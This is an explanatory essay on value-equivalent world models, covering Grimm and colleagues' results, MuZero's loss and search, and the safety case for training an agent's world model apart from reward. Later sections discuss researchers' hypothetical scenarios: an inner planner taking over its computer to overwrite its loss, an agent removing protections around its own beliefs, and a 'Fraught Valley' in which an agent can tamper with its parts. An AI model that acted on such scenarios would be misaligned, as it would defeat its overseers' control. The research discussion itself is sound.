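Grimm and colleagues prove that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. For example, suppose an agent can press button A or button B, and its data contain equal numbers of each press. Button A always turns a lamp on and button B always turns it off. A door opens with probability 0.9 after button A and 0.1 after button B. Given the button, the lamp and the door are independent. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the door opens and nothing for the lamp.

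Call the lamp $y$ and the door $x$. Suppose the model is so small that it can make only one of them depend on the button. For the other it has to use the overall frequency, which is one half in both cases. Information theory gives the cost of each choice. The button determines the lamp completely, so ignoring that connection loses 1 bit per press. The information it gives about the door is

$$1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

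These losses are also the two models' KL divergences from the truth.

| | Lamp depends on the button | Door depends on the button |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the truth | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Predicted chance that button A opens the door | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Predicted chance that button B opens the door | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Squared error in expected reward | 0.16 | 0 |

Likelihood training selects the lamp model because it has the lower divergence. With that model, a planner has no reason to prefer either button, and if it chooses at random, it opens the door half the time. A value loss selects the door model, with which the planner presses A and succeeds 90% of the time. More data wouldn't change either choice, since the frequencies in the example are already exact. A model with room for both features would help, because likelihood training would then learn both the lamp and the door, and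 the planner would choose the same button under either loss.

In this example, planning with the likelihood-trained model doesn't settle which action to take. In an example from Grimm and colleagues, it clearly favors the wrong one. There are three states, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in $s_1$. It always returns to $s_1$ from $s_2$ and $s_3$, so only its choice of action in $s_1$ matters, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. The model can assign any probability to $s_2$, but it must split the remaining probability equally between $s_1$ and $s_3$.

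| Probability of moving from $s_1$ to $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Model with the highest likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Model with the lowest value loss | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The best action is $a$. The likelihood-trained model matches the probability of $s_2$ exactly for both actions, but it must then underestimate how often $a$ leads back to $s_1$, so the planner picks $b$. The value-trained model assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs 40% of the time, but the planner still picks $a$ because $s_2$ and $s_3$ have the same value, and confusing them doesn't change an action's estimated value. No model of this form is exactly value equivalent here, so the example also shows that an approximate match can be enough.

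### Proper value equivalence

Value equivalence leaves the designer to choose both the policies and the functions, and with too many functions the acceptable class shrinks to the true model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the need to choose functions. They apply the Bellman operator $k$ times before comparing the model with the environment, and let $k$ grow without limit. Since repeating the operator turns any starting guess into the policy's true value function, the choice of function stops mattering. The condition becomes

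$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of the policy $\pi$ calculated in the model. A model that satisfies this is properly value equivalent for $\Pi$.

Many models can satisfy the condition even if $\Pi$ contains every policy, partly because parts of the state may have no effect on value. If a game has a moving background that never affects the score, a model can predict any motion for the background and still satisfy the condition, because no value function depends on the background. Ordinary value equivalence with every function as a test would rule out a model that gets the background wrong, since some of those functions depend on it.

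Errors can also cancel out. If an action leads to a state worth 6, a model that predicts an even chance of states worth 4 and 8 gives the same expected value. Proper value equivalence is a much stricter requirement, because the errors have to cancel for every policy in $\Pi$. Grimm and colleagues nevertheless found models that meet it. In one model of a grid of four rooms, the agent moves diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, but the model still gives every policy its true value.

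If $\Pi$ contains every policy, a planner can use any of these models to find an optimal policy, without identifying which model is closest to the truth. The best policy in the model has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Each policy has the same values in the real environment as in the model, so the policy that is best in the model is also best in the real environment.

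It is also enough for a model to give the right values for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because an environment of this kind always has a best policy that is deterministic. More models are then acceptable, including some that give the wrong value to a policy that acts at random, since such a policy can go back and forth between two states in ways that no deterministic policy can.

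Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee. Suppose an environment has a single state and a discount of 0.9, and action $a$ earns 1 each time while action $b$ earns 0.5. Always taking $a$ is then worth 10, and always taking $b$ is worth 5. If $\Pi$ contains only the policy that always takes $b$, an acceptable model must give that policy a value of 5 but may predict that $a$ earns nothing. The planner will then choose $b$ and earn half of what it could. Covering only the best policy doesn't work either. A model that correctly gives always taking $a$ a value of 10 could predict that $b$ earns 2 each time, for a total of 20, and the planner would again choose $b$.

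Covering every deterministic policy quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows. With two actions per state, four states allow 16 policies and twenty allow more than a million. Training can therefore only approximate the ideal that the theorem describes.

To train a model towards this ideal, Grimm and colleagues use the loss

$$L_{\text{PVE}}=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v_\pi\big\|,$$

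where the double bars measure the size of the difference across states. The calculation starts with the policy's true values, runs $k$ Bellman steps in the model, and checks whether the same values come back. If they do for every policy in $\Pi$, the model is properly value equivalent, whatever $k$ is. Each policy has to pass only the test that uses its own value function, and not those of all the other policies. The agent doesn't know the true value functions, however, so in practice it has to use estimates.

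### How MuZero works

The best-known agent of this type is DeepMind's MuZero. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and chose moves by searching through possible continuations. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, AlphaZero relied on a game engine that could compute the exact position after any legal move. MuZero kept the search but replaced the game engine with a learned model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

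MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function turns the observations so far into an internal state, $z^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state, $(\hat r^k,z^k)=g_\theta(z^{k-1},a^k)$.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and returns a suggested policy and an estimated value, $(\hat\pi^k,\hat v^k)=f_\theta(z^k)$.

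The superscript counts imagined steps. Here $h_\theta$ is a function, not the memory $h_t$ of the Dreamer agents. MuZero has no decoder, and no loss compares its imagined states with encodings of what the agent later sees. An internal state doesn't have to correspond to a board position or a screen. In the designers' words, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The dynamics function returns one next state, not a range of possibilities, and the designers left environments with chance events to later work.

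Training begins with a recorded stretch of play. The program computes $z^0$ from the observations up to time $t$, then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions that the agent actually took. The model receives no further observations during these steps. This is called unrolling the model, and it matters because a search also applies the dynamics function to its own output many times in a row. With $K=5$, the loss is

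$$L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r\big(r_{t+k},\hat r^k\big)+\ell^v\big(G_{t+k},\hat v^k\big)+\ell^p\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k},\hat\pi^k\big)\Big]+\beta\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed one. The second compares the predicted value with a target $G_{t+k}$, which is the discounted sum of the next $n$ real rewards plus the value that a search gave to the position after them. For board games, the target is the final result. The third term compares the predicted policy with the one the search produced at that point in the game. The last term discourages very large parameters.

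The gradient passes back through all five steps and into the representation function, so a reward five moves later can change how MuZero encodes the current position. Unlike Dreamer, MuZero trains its model, value estimate and policy together on this one loss. Each of the three predictions has a target to match, and no term in the loss simply pushes predicted reward upwards. But a search inside the model helps produce the policy and value targets, so those targets depend partly on the model's own predictions.

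The search itself is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and explores the promising branches more deeply. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Starting from $z^0$, the program moves down the tree. At each internal state $z$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest score, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write as

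$$Q(z,a)+c\,\hat\pi(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

2. On reaching an action that it hasn't yet tried from that state, it uses the dynamics function to compute the reward and the next internal state, and the prediction function to estimate how good that state is.
3. It combines this estimate with the predicted rewards along the path and updates the records of every action on the way.

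$Q(z,a)$ is the estimated value of an action from the simulations so far, and $N(z,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. Suppose the search has tried one action eight times, with an estimated value of 0.5, and another once, with an estimated value of 0.4, and the suggested policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores are 0.75 and 1.15, so the next simulation tries the second action despite its lower estimated value. As the counts grow, the second part of the score shrinks and the estimated values matter more.

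MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then picks an action at random, favoring those the search tried more often. The proportion of times the search tried each action also becomes the policy target in later training. The policy learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search more efficient.

MuZero's search uses the model only for rewards, values and suggested actions, which are what the loss trains the model to predict. With this design, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules.

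### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Schrittwieser and colleagues had already used the phrase "value equivalence" for earlier models whose total rewards along a path match those of the real environment. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues made the connection to MuZero precise by showing that, under some assumptions, the square of the proper value-equivalence loss for the policy $\pi$ that collected the data is at most a fixed multiple of MuZero's average loss. Reducing MuZero's loss therefore lowers the upper bound on the value-equivalence loss.

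They work with a simplified loss, which keeps the reward and value terms, uses squared errors for both and drops the policy term. They also assume that the search's value estimates are the same as the network's. The argument starts from an inequality that holds for any estimate $v$ of the value function:

$$\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v_\pi\big\|\;\le\;(\gamma^k+\gamma^j)\,\|v_\pi-v\|+\big\|\mathcal T^{\,j}_\pi v-\tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v\big\|.$$

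The left side is the proper value-equivalence loss for one policy. The first term on the right depends on how wrong the value estimate is, and the second compares $j$ Bellman steps in the real environment with $k$ steps in the model. The inequality holds because each Bellman step shrinks the difference between two functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. For MuZero, Grimm and colleagues set $k=K$ and $j=K+n$.

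MuZero's loss limits both terms on the right. Before any imagined step, it compares the value estimate with $n$ real rewards plus the estimate for the state that follows them. Only the true value function agrees with itself in this way everywhere, so a small error here means that $v$ is close to $v_\pi$:

$$\|v-v_\pi\|\le\frac{\|\mathcal T^{\,n}_\pi v-v\|}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

The other term compares $K+n$ real steps with $K$ imagined ones. The loss checks the rewards predicted during the $K$ imagined steps against the real ones, and checks the value estimate at the end of them against $n$ more real rewards and a later estimate. Together these errors limit the whole difference. Random variation in the rewards doesn't upset the argument, because the average squared error on individual outcomes can't be smaller than the squared error of the averages. Putting the pieces together gives

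$$C\;\mathbb E\left[L^{\text{simple}}_t\right]\;\ge\;\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,K}_\pi v_\pi\big\|^2.$$

The constant $C$ can be large. It depends on the discount, on $K$ and $n$, and on an assumption that the value estimate's error in the worst state is at most $g$ times its average error over the states the agent visits. That assumption is doubtful for states the agent rarely reaches. Even if $g$ is 1, its lowest possible value, a discount of 0.997 with $K=5$ and $n=10$ gives a $C$ of roughly 4,800, so the value-equivalence error could be up to 69 times the square root of the average loss. The result explains why MuZero's training pushes its model towards value equivalence, but it gives only a loose bound on how close a trained model will get.

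More seriously, the bound covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Search is useful because it considers actions that the current policy wouldn't take, and the bound doesn't cover those actions. Grimm and colleagues suggested in 2020 that MuZero does well because its loss involves many policies and many functions, but the 2021 proof doesn't establish that. To address the single-policy limit, they stored past policies and trained the model on those policies' values too, which improved results slightly. MuZero's value predictions become less accurate for policies that differ more from the one that collected its data, as He and colleagues found. The suggested policy in the search formula reduces the effect of this inaccuracy by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

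## The claim that separate training makes an agent's beliefs involuntary

The designers of Dreamer keep the policy's gradient out of the world model for practical reasons. Some AI safety researchers think there is a more important reason for the same separation. If reward could change an agent's beliefs, the agent might come to believe whatever it was rewarded for believing. The argument comes mostly from LessWrong posts by two of these researchers, Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes. Neither presents it as a thesis about doxastic involuntarism, though Demski comes close. He once suggested that people's goals bias their beliefs, but that the damage is limited because nobody can fully choose what to believe.

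### Changing the map to fit the territory

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski asks how learning can revise beliefs to fit the world without also encouraging the learner to change the world to fit its beliefs. Either change can improve accuracy. For example, someone who has forecast a fire could raise their score by starting one. Yet ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to give the right answers to a series of questions, creates little pressure to change the world in this way.

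Suppose a network could answer one question slightly wrong in a way that made the next question much easier. The wrong answer adds 0.1 to the loss on the first question, and the trick reduces the loss on the second by 1, so the total loss falls by 0.9. Training still discourages the trick, because it computes a gradient for each question separately. The first gradient weakens whatever produced the wrong answer, and the second strengthens whatever answered the easier question, which could be a part of the network that did nothing to make it easier. Demski compares such parts to parasites, because they are strengthened by the trick without being weakened for the wrong answer, and he expects them to crowd out the manipulative parts.

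He describes the loss as depending on the parameters through two channels. One is the quality of each answer, given the question. The other is the effect of the network's answers on later questions. Training follows the first and ignores the second, just as it would with a stop-gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{sg}(\theta)\big).$$

This stop-gradient results from treating the data as given, so no programmer has to write it. Reinforcement learning has no such block. It credits actions with rewards that arrive later, so it would reinforce a small sacrifice now for a large gain afterwards. The argument is informal, and Demski allows an exception when the same part of the network both sets up the trick and exploits it.

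Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) adds that learning to act seems to depend on learning to predict. If a predictor forecasts rain and the day is sunny, the error shows which way to adjust the forecast. But if an agent receives a reward of 3, the reward alone doesn't show which of its actions earned it, or what other actions would have earned. If the agent had predicted 5, it probably made a mistake, and if it had predicted 1, it probably did something worth repeating. So the agent needs a prediction before it can learn from the reward. In Dreamer, the value estimate provides that prediction.

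Demski therefore describes a two-part system. An "incorruptible" epistemic part learns what is true, and its predictions supply the gradients for an instrumental part that learns what to do. If reward also trained the epistemic part, the feedback would become meaningless. As a warning, he cites a design from early AI research in which small rules gave one another credit for useful work. Some rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves, and the researchers found this hard to fix.

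The two-part system may be convenient rather than strictly necessary. Policy-gradient methods can credit a reward to every action that came before it and rely on the mistakes averaging out. When a commenter raised one such method, REINFORCE, Demski accepted it as a plausible counterexample. He was more doubtful when he revised the post, because the mistakes seemed to average out only if the agent kept returning to the same situations.

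### Ned and the spider

Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) uses a thought experiment to describe what could happen without the separation. A deity redesigns the human brain so that a single rule trains all of it. After something very bad happens, backpropagation adjusts synapses throughout the brain to make that event less likely in similar situations. Ned, a man given this brain, is camping in the outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

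Ned becomes less keen on camping in the outback, as the deity intended. He also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider.

A simple formula shows why these changes come together. Let $a$ be the probability that Ned goes camping, $b$ the probability that he opens his eyes, and $q$ the probability that he recognises the spider. If recognising it causes an alarm of strength 10, the expected alarm is

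$$A = 10\,a\,b\,q.$$

With $a=0.5$, $b=0.8$ and $q=0.9$, the alarm is 3.6. Its slope is 7.2 with respect to $a$, 4.5 with respect to $b$ and 4 with respect to $q$. All three slopes are positive, so a step that reduces the alarm lowers all three probabilities, and the calculation doesn't distinguish $a$, a decision, from $q$, a perception.

A stop-gradient around $q$ would protect Ned's ability to recognise spiders. If his visual system also had its own predictive loss, the encounter would raise $q$, because there really was a spider. But he would still learn to keep his eyes shut, since the stop-gradient doesn't affect $b$.

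Ned's own recognition of the spider sets off the alarm, so he can reduce the alarm by failing to recognise spiders. If the bad event were a bite instead, poor recognition would lead to more bites, and training on actual bites would tend to improve his eyesight. The danger is therefore clearest for an agent that calculates its reward from its own model, as Dreamer does when it trains in imagination.

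Byrnes thinks brains avoid Ned's problem by not training everything on the main reward signal. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which help calculate reward, seem not to learn at all. This can be inconvenient, as when Byrnes knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe but turns back because his brainstem reacts as if it weren't.

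### Leaving reward out altogether

Ned and Dreamer both need rewards because they have to learn how to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that only answers questions. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

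The weight of a theory $T$, given data $D$, is its Bayesian posterior probability:

$$P(T|D)\ \propto\ 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D|T).$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits, and $P(D|T)$ is the probability it gives to the data. A theory gains weight by being short and by fitting the data, regardless of whether anyone would like it to be true. A hidden agenda that added ten bits to a theory's length would cut its prior weight by a factor of 1,024.

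Generative flow networks, one of the proposed training methods, learn to sample objects in proportion to a number called the "reward". For Scientist AI, that number would be the product on the right of the formula, which measures how good an explanation is. The method samples explanations in proportion to this number instead of looking for a single best one.

Training would use a fixed dataset and change only the system's internal parameters. The paper contrasts this with training a predictor to maximize its long-run accuracy, which could reward it for making the world more predictable. The system would also treat a written claim only as evidence that someone wrote it, and infer separately whether the claim is true. Otherwise, it might learn to imitate people, including their goals and lies.

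In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a requirement called consequence-invariance. Training must not favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. This forbids more than a stop-gradient does. For instance, developers couldn't save several versions of a predictor and keep the one that made the smallest errors after release. They could use observations made after release, but only as ordinary data in a later round of training.

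Rewarding only accuracy might still produce a system with goals. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai pointed out that training could create an inner planner whose goal is a low number in the memory location that stores the loss. It would answer well throughout training, because good answers lower the number. Once it was capable enough, it might take over the computer and overwrite the number. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because learned goals tend to be simple. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, for example, rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai replied that with varied enough data and enough training, the more complicated goal would score better. Demski accepted that ignoring effects on later questions doesn't guarantee that a learner changes only its beliefs and not the world.

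Bengio and colleagues try to limit this danger with a probability bound. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a filter that blocks risky answers, would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. They then group all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, and prove that at any point in training

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

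$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous predictors at most 100 times more common, the probability that training produces one is at most one in ten million.

Those figures are illustrative, since the paper doesn't measure either quantity. It argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because the harms in question would take many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards those errors for their consequences. The second argument is harder to check. *AI and World Models* (2026) had already objected that a Scientist AI built from neural networks would have no tractable theory, so nobody could prove general results about it. The bound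 is a general result, but applying it requires knowing how training changes a neural network, and the same objection applies to that step.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Involuntarism is the claim that believers can't change their beliefs just by deciding to. Alston, for example, couldn't believe that the United States was still a colony, whatever anyone offered him. Separate training restricts only the training process. Ned doesn't choose to overlook spiders, and couldn't choose to, so his beliefs are as involuntary as anyone's, but reward still corrupts them. An agent with a separately trained world model, on the other hand, might be able to change a prediction just by deciding to, if it could edit its own parameters.

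Separate training is neither necessary nor sufficient for involuntary belief, but it removes one of the ways a payoff can cause a belief. It is therefore a better answer to Bennett's example of a creature wired so that wanting to believe something immediately causes the belief than to Alston's example of a person offered $500 million to believe something.

Williams thought that believing at will is impossible because of what belief is, but a programmer can train a world model on reward by deleting a stop-gradient. Dreamer 4's designers reported small gains from letting the policy's training change the transformer too. Someone who agrees with Williams could answer that a model altered in this way would no longer contain beliefs, because its states would have lost their regular connection with the world. But the designer would still have the same problem, since the agent would go on acting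 on those states whether or not we called them beliefs.

The comparison works better for indirect control. People can't decide what to believe, but they can choose what to read, and a separately trained agent can likewise choose what it observes, as Ned does when he keeps his eyes shut. According to Syndicate's symposium on *Believing Against the Evidence*, the philosopher Miriam McCormick thinks people lack direct control over their beliefs but are still responsible for the mechanisms that produce them. Someone who knows their eyesight is bad and trusts it anyway deserves blame. By that standard, a designer is responsible for how the agent gathers the world model's training data, even if reward was never used to update the model's parameters.

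Scientist AI has less of this problem because it has no policy for choosing observations. However, Bengio's 2025 paper warns that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out its answers and feeding back the results.

People can't lift the restriction on choosing their own beliefs, even for a large reward, though a hypnotist might get around it. The designer of an AI system can lift the system's restriction at any time and may have reasons to. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard way of training leading models. A developer who chose such a design would have to keep resisting the more familiar one. A capable agent with access to its own code could also lift the restriction, so it matters whether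 it would want to.

### One reward signal or several

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs separate signals. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to produce abilities such as perception and language. On this view, an agent learns to see accurately because doing so earns more reward. Ned would eventually learn to recognise spiders, provided that the ones he missed bit him.

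Byrnes finds the argument ambiguous. If "reward" includes reproductive success over many generations, he thinks the claim is trivially true, since evolution produced perception and language, though it did so by producing brains that learn from several signals. If the claim is that one reward signal drives all learning within a lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false of animals, because so much of the brain learns in other ways. He also expects defenders of the claim to reply that a system with several signals is still reinforcement learning, only a more sophisticated kind. He accepts that, but didn't think it was what the paper meant.

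Byrnes uses a young bird learning to sing to show why a single reward signal can fail. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides between practising and looking for food needs roughly the opposite, because a bird that sings badly has more reason to practise. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, since a bird that improves slowly would then give up. According to Byrnes, the two areas evolved to receive different signals, which solves the problem.

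This is good evidence against a single signal, but it doesn't show that perception in particular must be free of reward. The evolutionary version of the argument also shows that separate training doesn't fully shield beliefs from reward. A developer who builds many agents and keeps those that earn the most reward is selecting whole agents, including their world models, even if every agent has its stop-gradients in place.

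### What practical concerns may decide

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls the two-part system he describes "dissatisfying, and impractical". An agent has limited computing power and should spend it on predicting things that matter, but what matters depends on its goals. He sees a risk that those goals will corrupt the epistemic part if they can influence it. If they can't, the agent may waste computing power on predicting details that don't affect its actions.

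Supporters of value-equivalent models make the same complaint about predictive models, and their solution suggests that Demski's dilemma is too stark. Training a model to predict reward lets practical importance influence what it represents, without pushing predicted rewards upwards as a reward-maximising gradient could.

Byrnes suggested another compromise in his discussion with Demski. He thinks a chemical signal in the brain, acetylcholine, lets a person's goals influence how much the predictive system learns from an event. In the notation for training a network, this amounts to

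$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,w\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pred}},$$

where $w$ is never negative and is larger for events that matter. Every update still moves the prediction towards what happened, and goals affect only the size of the step. This protection is incomplete, because an agent with full control of $w$ could set it to zero whenever the news was bad. Byrnes believes that people have only partial control, and that fixed mechanisms also mark some events as important whether or not the person wants to learn from them.

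Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, questioned whether beliefs and goals have to be separate. In her approach, a hypothesis can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. She told Demski that the rule for updating such beliefs depends on the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and in a sense even on the agent's policy.

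A simplified case shows how that can happen. An agent knows that either theory A or theory B is true, assigns them no probabilities, and picks the plan whose worst outcome is best. It will toss a fair coin. On heads, it must bet on one of the theories and receives 4 if it is right. On tails, it receives 10 if B is true and nothing if A is true.

| Plan for heads | Expected payoff if A is true | Expected payoff if B is true | Worst case |
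|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Bet on B | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The agent plans to bet on A. If the payoffs for tails were reversed, it would plan to bet on B. So after the coin lands heads, the payoffs for tails still determine which theory the agent acts as if it believes, even though the coin toss is not evidence for either theory.

In this case, utility affects the agent's working beliefs without wishful thinking, because the agent acts as if the theory that would leave it worse off were true. This undermines the idea that a good reasoner must never let utility affect its beliefs, but it doesn't support training a world model to predict high rewards.

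### Would an agent keep its own separation?

Demski also worries that a two-part agent might not "tile", meaning that it might not choose to keep its own design when it modifies itself or builds a successor. The instrumental part pursues good results, while the epistemic part pursues accuracy. A consequentialist agent chooses actions for their results, and Demski writes of the two-part design in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, "That's not a consequentialist agent; that's two different consequentialist agents!" If the instrumental part gained control, it might remove the protection around the epistemic part, and with it the accurate predictions that made the agent effective.

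He holds this view tentatively. *Partial Agency* suggests that learning may naturally produce agents that pursue their goals through some channels and ignore others, in which case a protected epistemic part would not be strange. He also conceded to a commenter that calling it a second agent was too dramatic. An ordinary predictor follows its gradient and doesn't plan ways to become more accurate. He was still concerned that the rest of the agent must not be able to manipulate the epistemic part freely.

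Byrnes replies that an agent can want an accurate tool that doesn't share its goals. He would enjoy having access to AlphaZero and wouldn't mind that its only goal is to win at chess. Likewise, if he could rewrite his brain, he wouldn't train his low-level sensory processing on the reward signal that guides his decisions, because he wants to know what is really there. But if the tool were itself a powerful planner, he would want it to share his goals.

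This seems right for an agent with goals about the outside world. An agent that wants real diamonds has good reason to avoid seeing diamonds that aren't there. But if it wants a high predicted reward, false diamonds serve it just as well, and it has a reason to remove the separation. Byrnes's reply therefore shows that a two-part agent can be stable, but whether a particular one is depends on what its training made it want.

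Byrnes also worries about the time before an agent has settled goals. Early in training, it can't carry out a plan to interfere with its other parts. Later, if all goes well, it understands why its designers separated them and agrees. He calls any gap between those stages "The Fraught Valley", in which the agent can interfere but has no reason not to. He hopes designers can shorten it by making interference difficult and by giving the agent good motivations early. He doesn't think this is necessarily impossible, but describes the prospect as "a terrifying awful mess".

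Demski broadly agreed and proposed a further safeguard. If the epistemic part has access to the instrumental part's plans, it can take into account any attempts to mislead it. This would work only as long as nobody tampered with the hardware or the incoming data.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The two discussed the subject again under Demski's later post, *complete feedback*. Demski argues there that trainers should be able to correct any part of a system, including the hypotheses it uses internally. If they can give feedback only on some things, harmful hypotheses that fit all the feedback will always remain. For example, a system trained on reward may adopt the hypothesis that whatever earns reward is good, and its trainers cannot correct that hypothesis by giving more rewards.

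Byrnes proposed calling a system "purely epistemic" if its updates depend on whether things are true, not on whether they are good. This is very nearly the definition of separate training. Demski answered that such updates select for good predictions but can't exclude a hypothesis that uses its predictions as actions. He thought a purely epistemic system could contain no optimisation for anything except accuracy, even inside its hypotheses. Byrnes thought a designer could avoid the problem by restricting the world model to a simple form, such as a network of probabilities, that couldn't contain an inner planner. They didn't settle whether a model that simple could be powerful enough.

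They did agree about predictions that affect their own outcomes. Suppose a system predicts with probability $p$ that it will stand up, and then stands if $p$ is above 0.5 and stays seated otherwise. Let $y$ be 1 if it stands and 0 if it doesn't. Training on squared error, with the outcome held fixed, gives

$$p \leftarrow p + 2\eta\,(y-p).$$

With $\eta = 0.25$, a prediction that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.8, then 0.9, and approaches 1. One that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.2, then 0.1, and approaches 0. Both systems end up with perfectly accurate predictions, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

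Something else has to select between the predictions, and Byrnes thinks that in people this is a system that judges possibilities as good or bad. Reward can then determine which prediction an agent ends up with, even though every update to its world model made the model more accurate. When the prediction is about the agent's own movements, this is how the agent decides what to do. Similarly, someone who wants to believe that the office lights are on might switch them on.

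Predictions about other people are more worrying. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true, even though a forecast that the bank would survive might have been equally accurate. Demski therefore doubts that even a purely epistemic system, in his strict sense, would be safe, because it would ignore its effect on the world and could make harmful self-fulfilling forecasts by accident. Bengio's 2025 paper suggests asking how probable an event is if nobody acts on the answer. Bengio and colleagues would let the predictor account for the effects of its forecasts. A separate program would then choose among the self-fulfilling ones by explicit rules that people can inspect, so whoever writes the rules would decide which forecast the bank's customers see.

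## Whether reward in the loss makes a model flattering or only incomplete

Most predictions can't make themselves true. For these, the worry about mixing reward with belief is simply that an agent might come to expect good outcomes because they are good. Supporters of separate training want to prevent this, yet the designers of value-equivalent models deliberately put reward and value into the model's loss. A small example shows that this doesn't create the same risk, as long as the target value in the loss is accurate.

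### One prediction under three losses

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to dig at a certain spot. Digging can turn up nothing, silver or gold, worth 0, 5 and 10. The true probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so a dig is worth 2 on average.

With enough data, likelihood training recovers those probabilities. A value-equivalent loss depends only on the average, so it is zero both for the true probabilities and for a model with probabilities 0.8, 0 and 0.2, which leaves out the silver and predicts gold that isn't there. That model is false, but it doesn't overstate the value of digging. Training the model to maximise predicted reward, however, puts all the probability on gold.

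| Model | Nothing, silver, gold | Predicted value | Predicted value if silver is worth 10 and gold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, which likelihood training recovers | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Another model that the value-equivalent loss accepts | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| The reward-maximising model | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 5 |

The last column shows what happens if the prices of silver and gold are swapped. The spot is then worth 4, but the accepted model predicts 1, so the agent would undervalue it. If silver became worthless instead and gold stayed at 10, the same model would predict 2 when the true value was 0. The model can err in either direction because its training didn't favor one. If it were trained on both the original and the swapped prices, only the true probabilities would be accepted.

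The gradients show why the two losses behave so differently. A network usually gives each outcome a score and converts the scores into probabilities $q_i$. If $v_i$ is the value of outcome $i$ and $J$ is the average value the model predicts, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\,\text{score}_i}=q_i\,(v_i-J).$$

A reward-maximising step follows this slope. A step on the value loss $(J-2)^2$ follows the same slope multiplied by $2(2-J)$. Suppose training starts with all three outcomes equally likely, so that $J$ is 5. The slopes are about −1.7 for nothing, 0 for silver and 1.7 for gold. The reward-maximising step makes gold more likely, while the value-loss step multiplies the slopes by −6 and makes gold less likely. When $J$ reaches 2, the multiplier is zero and the value loss stops changing the model, whereas reward-maximising steps continue until the model predicts only gold.

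Value equivalence therefore determines what a model must predict accurately, whereas reward maximisation determines the predictions themselves. MuZero's loss is value-equivalent because it compares each prediction with a target.

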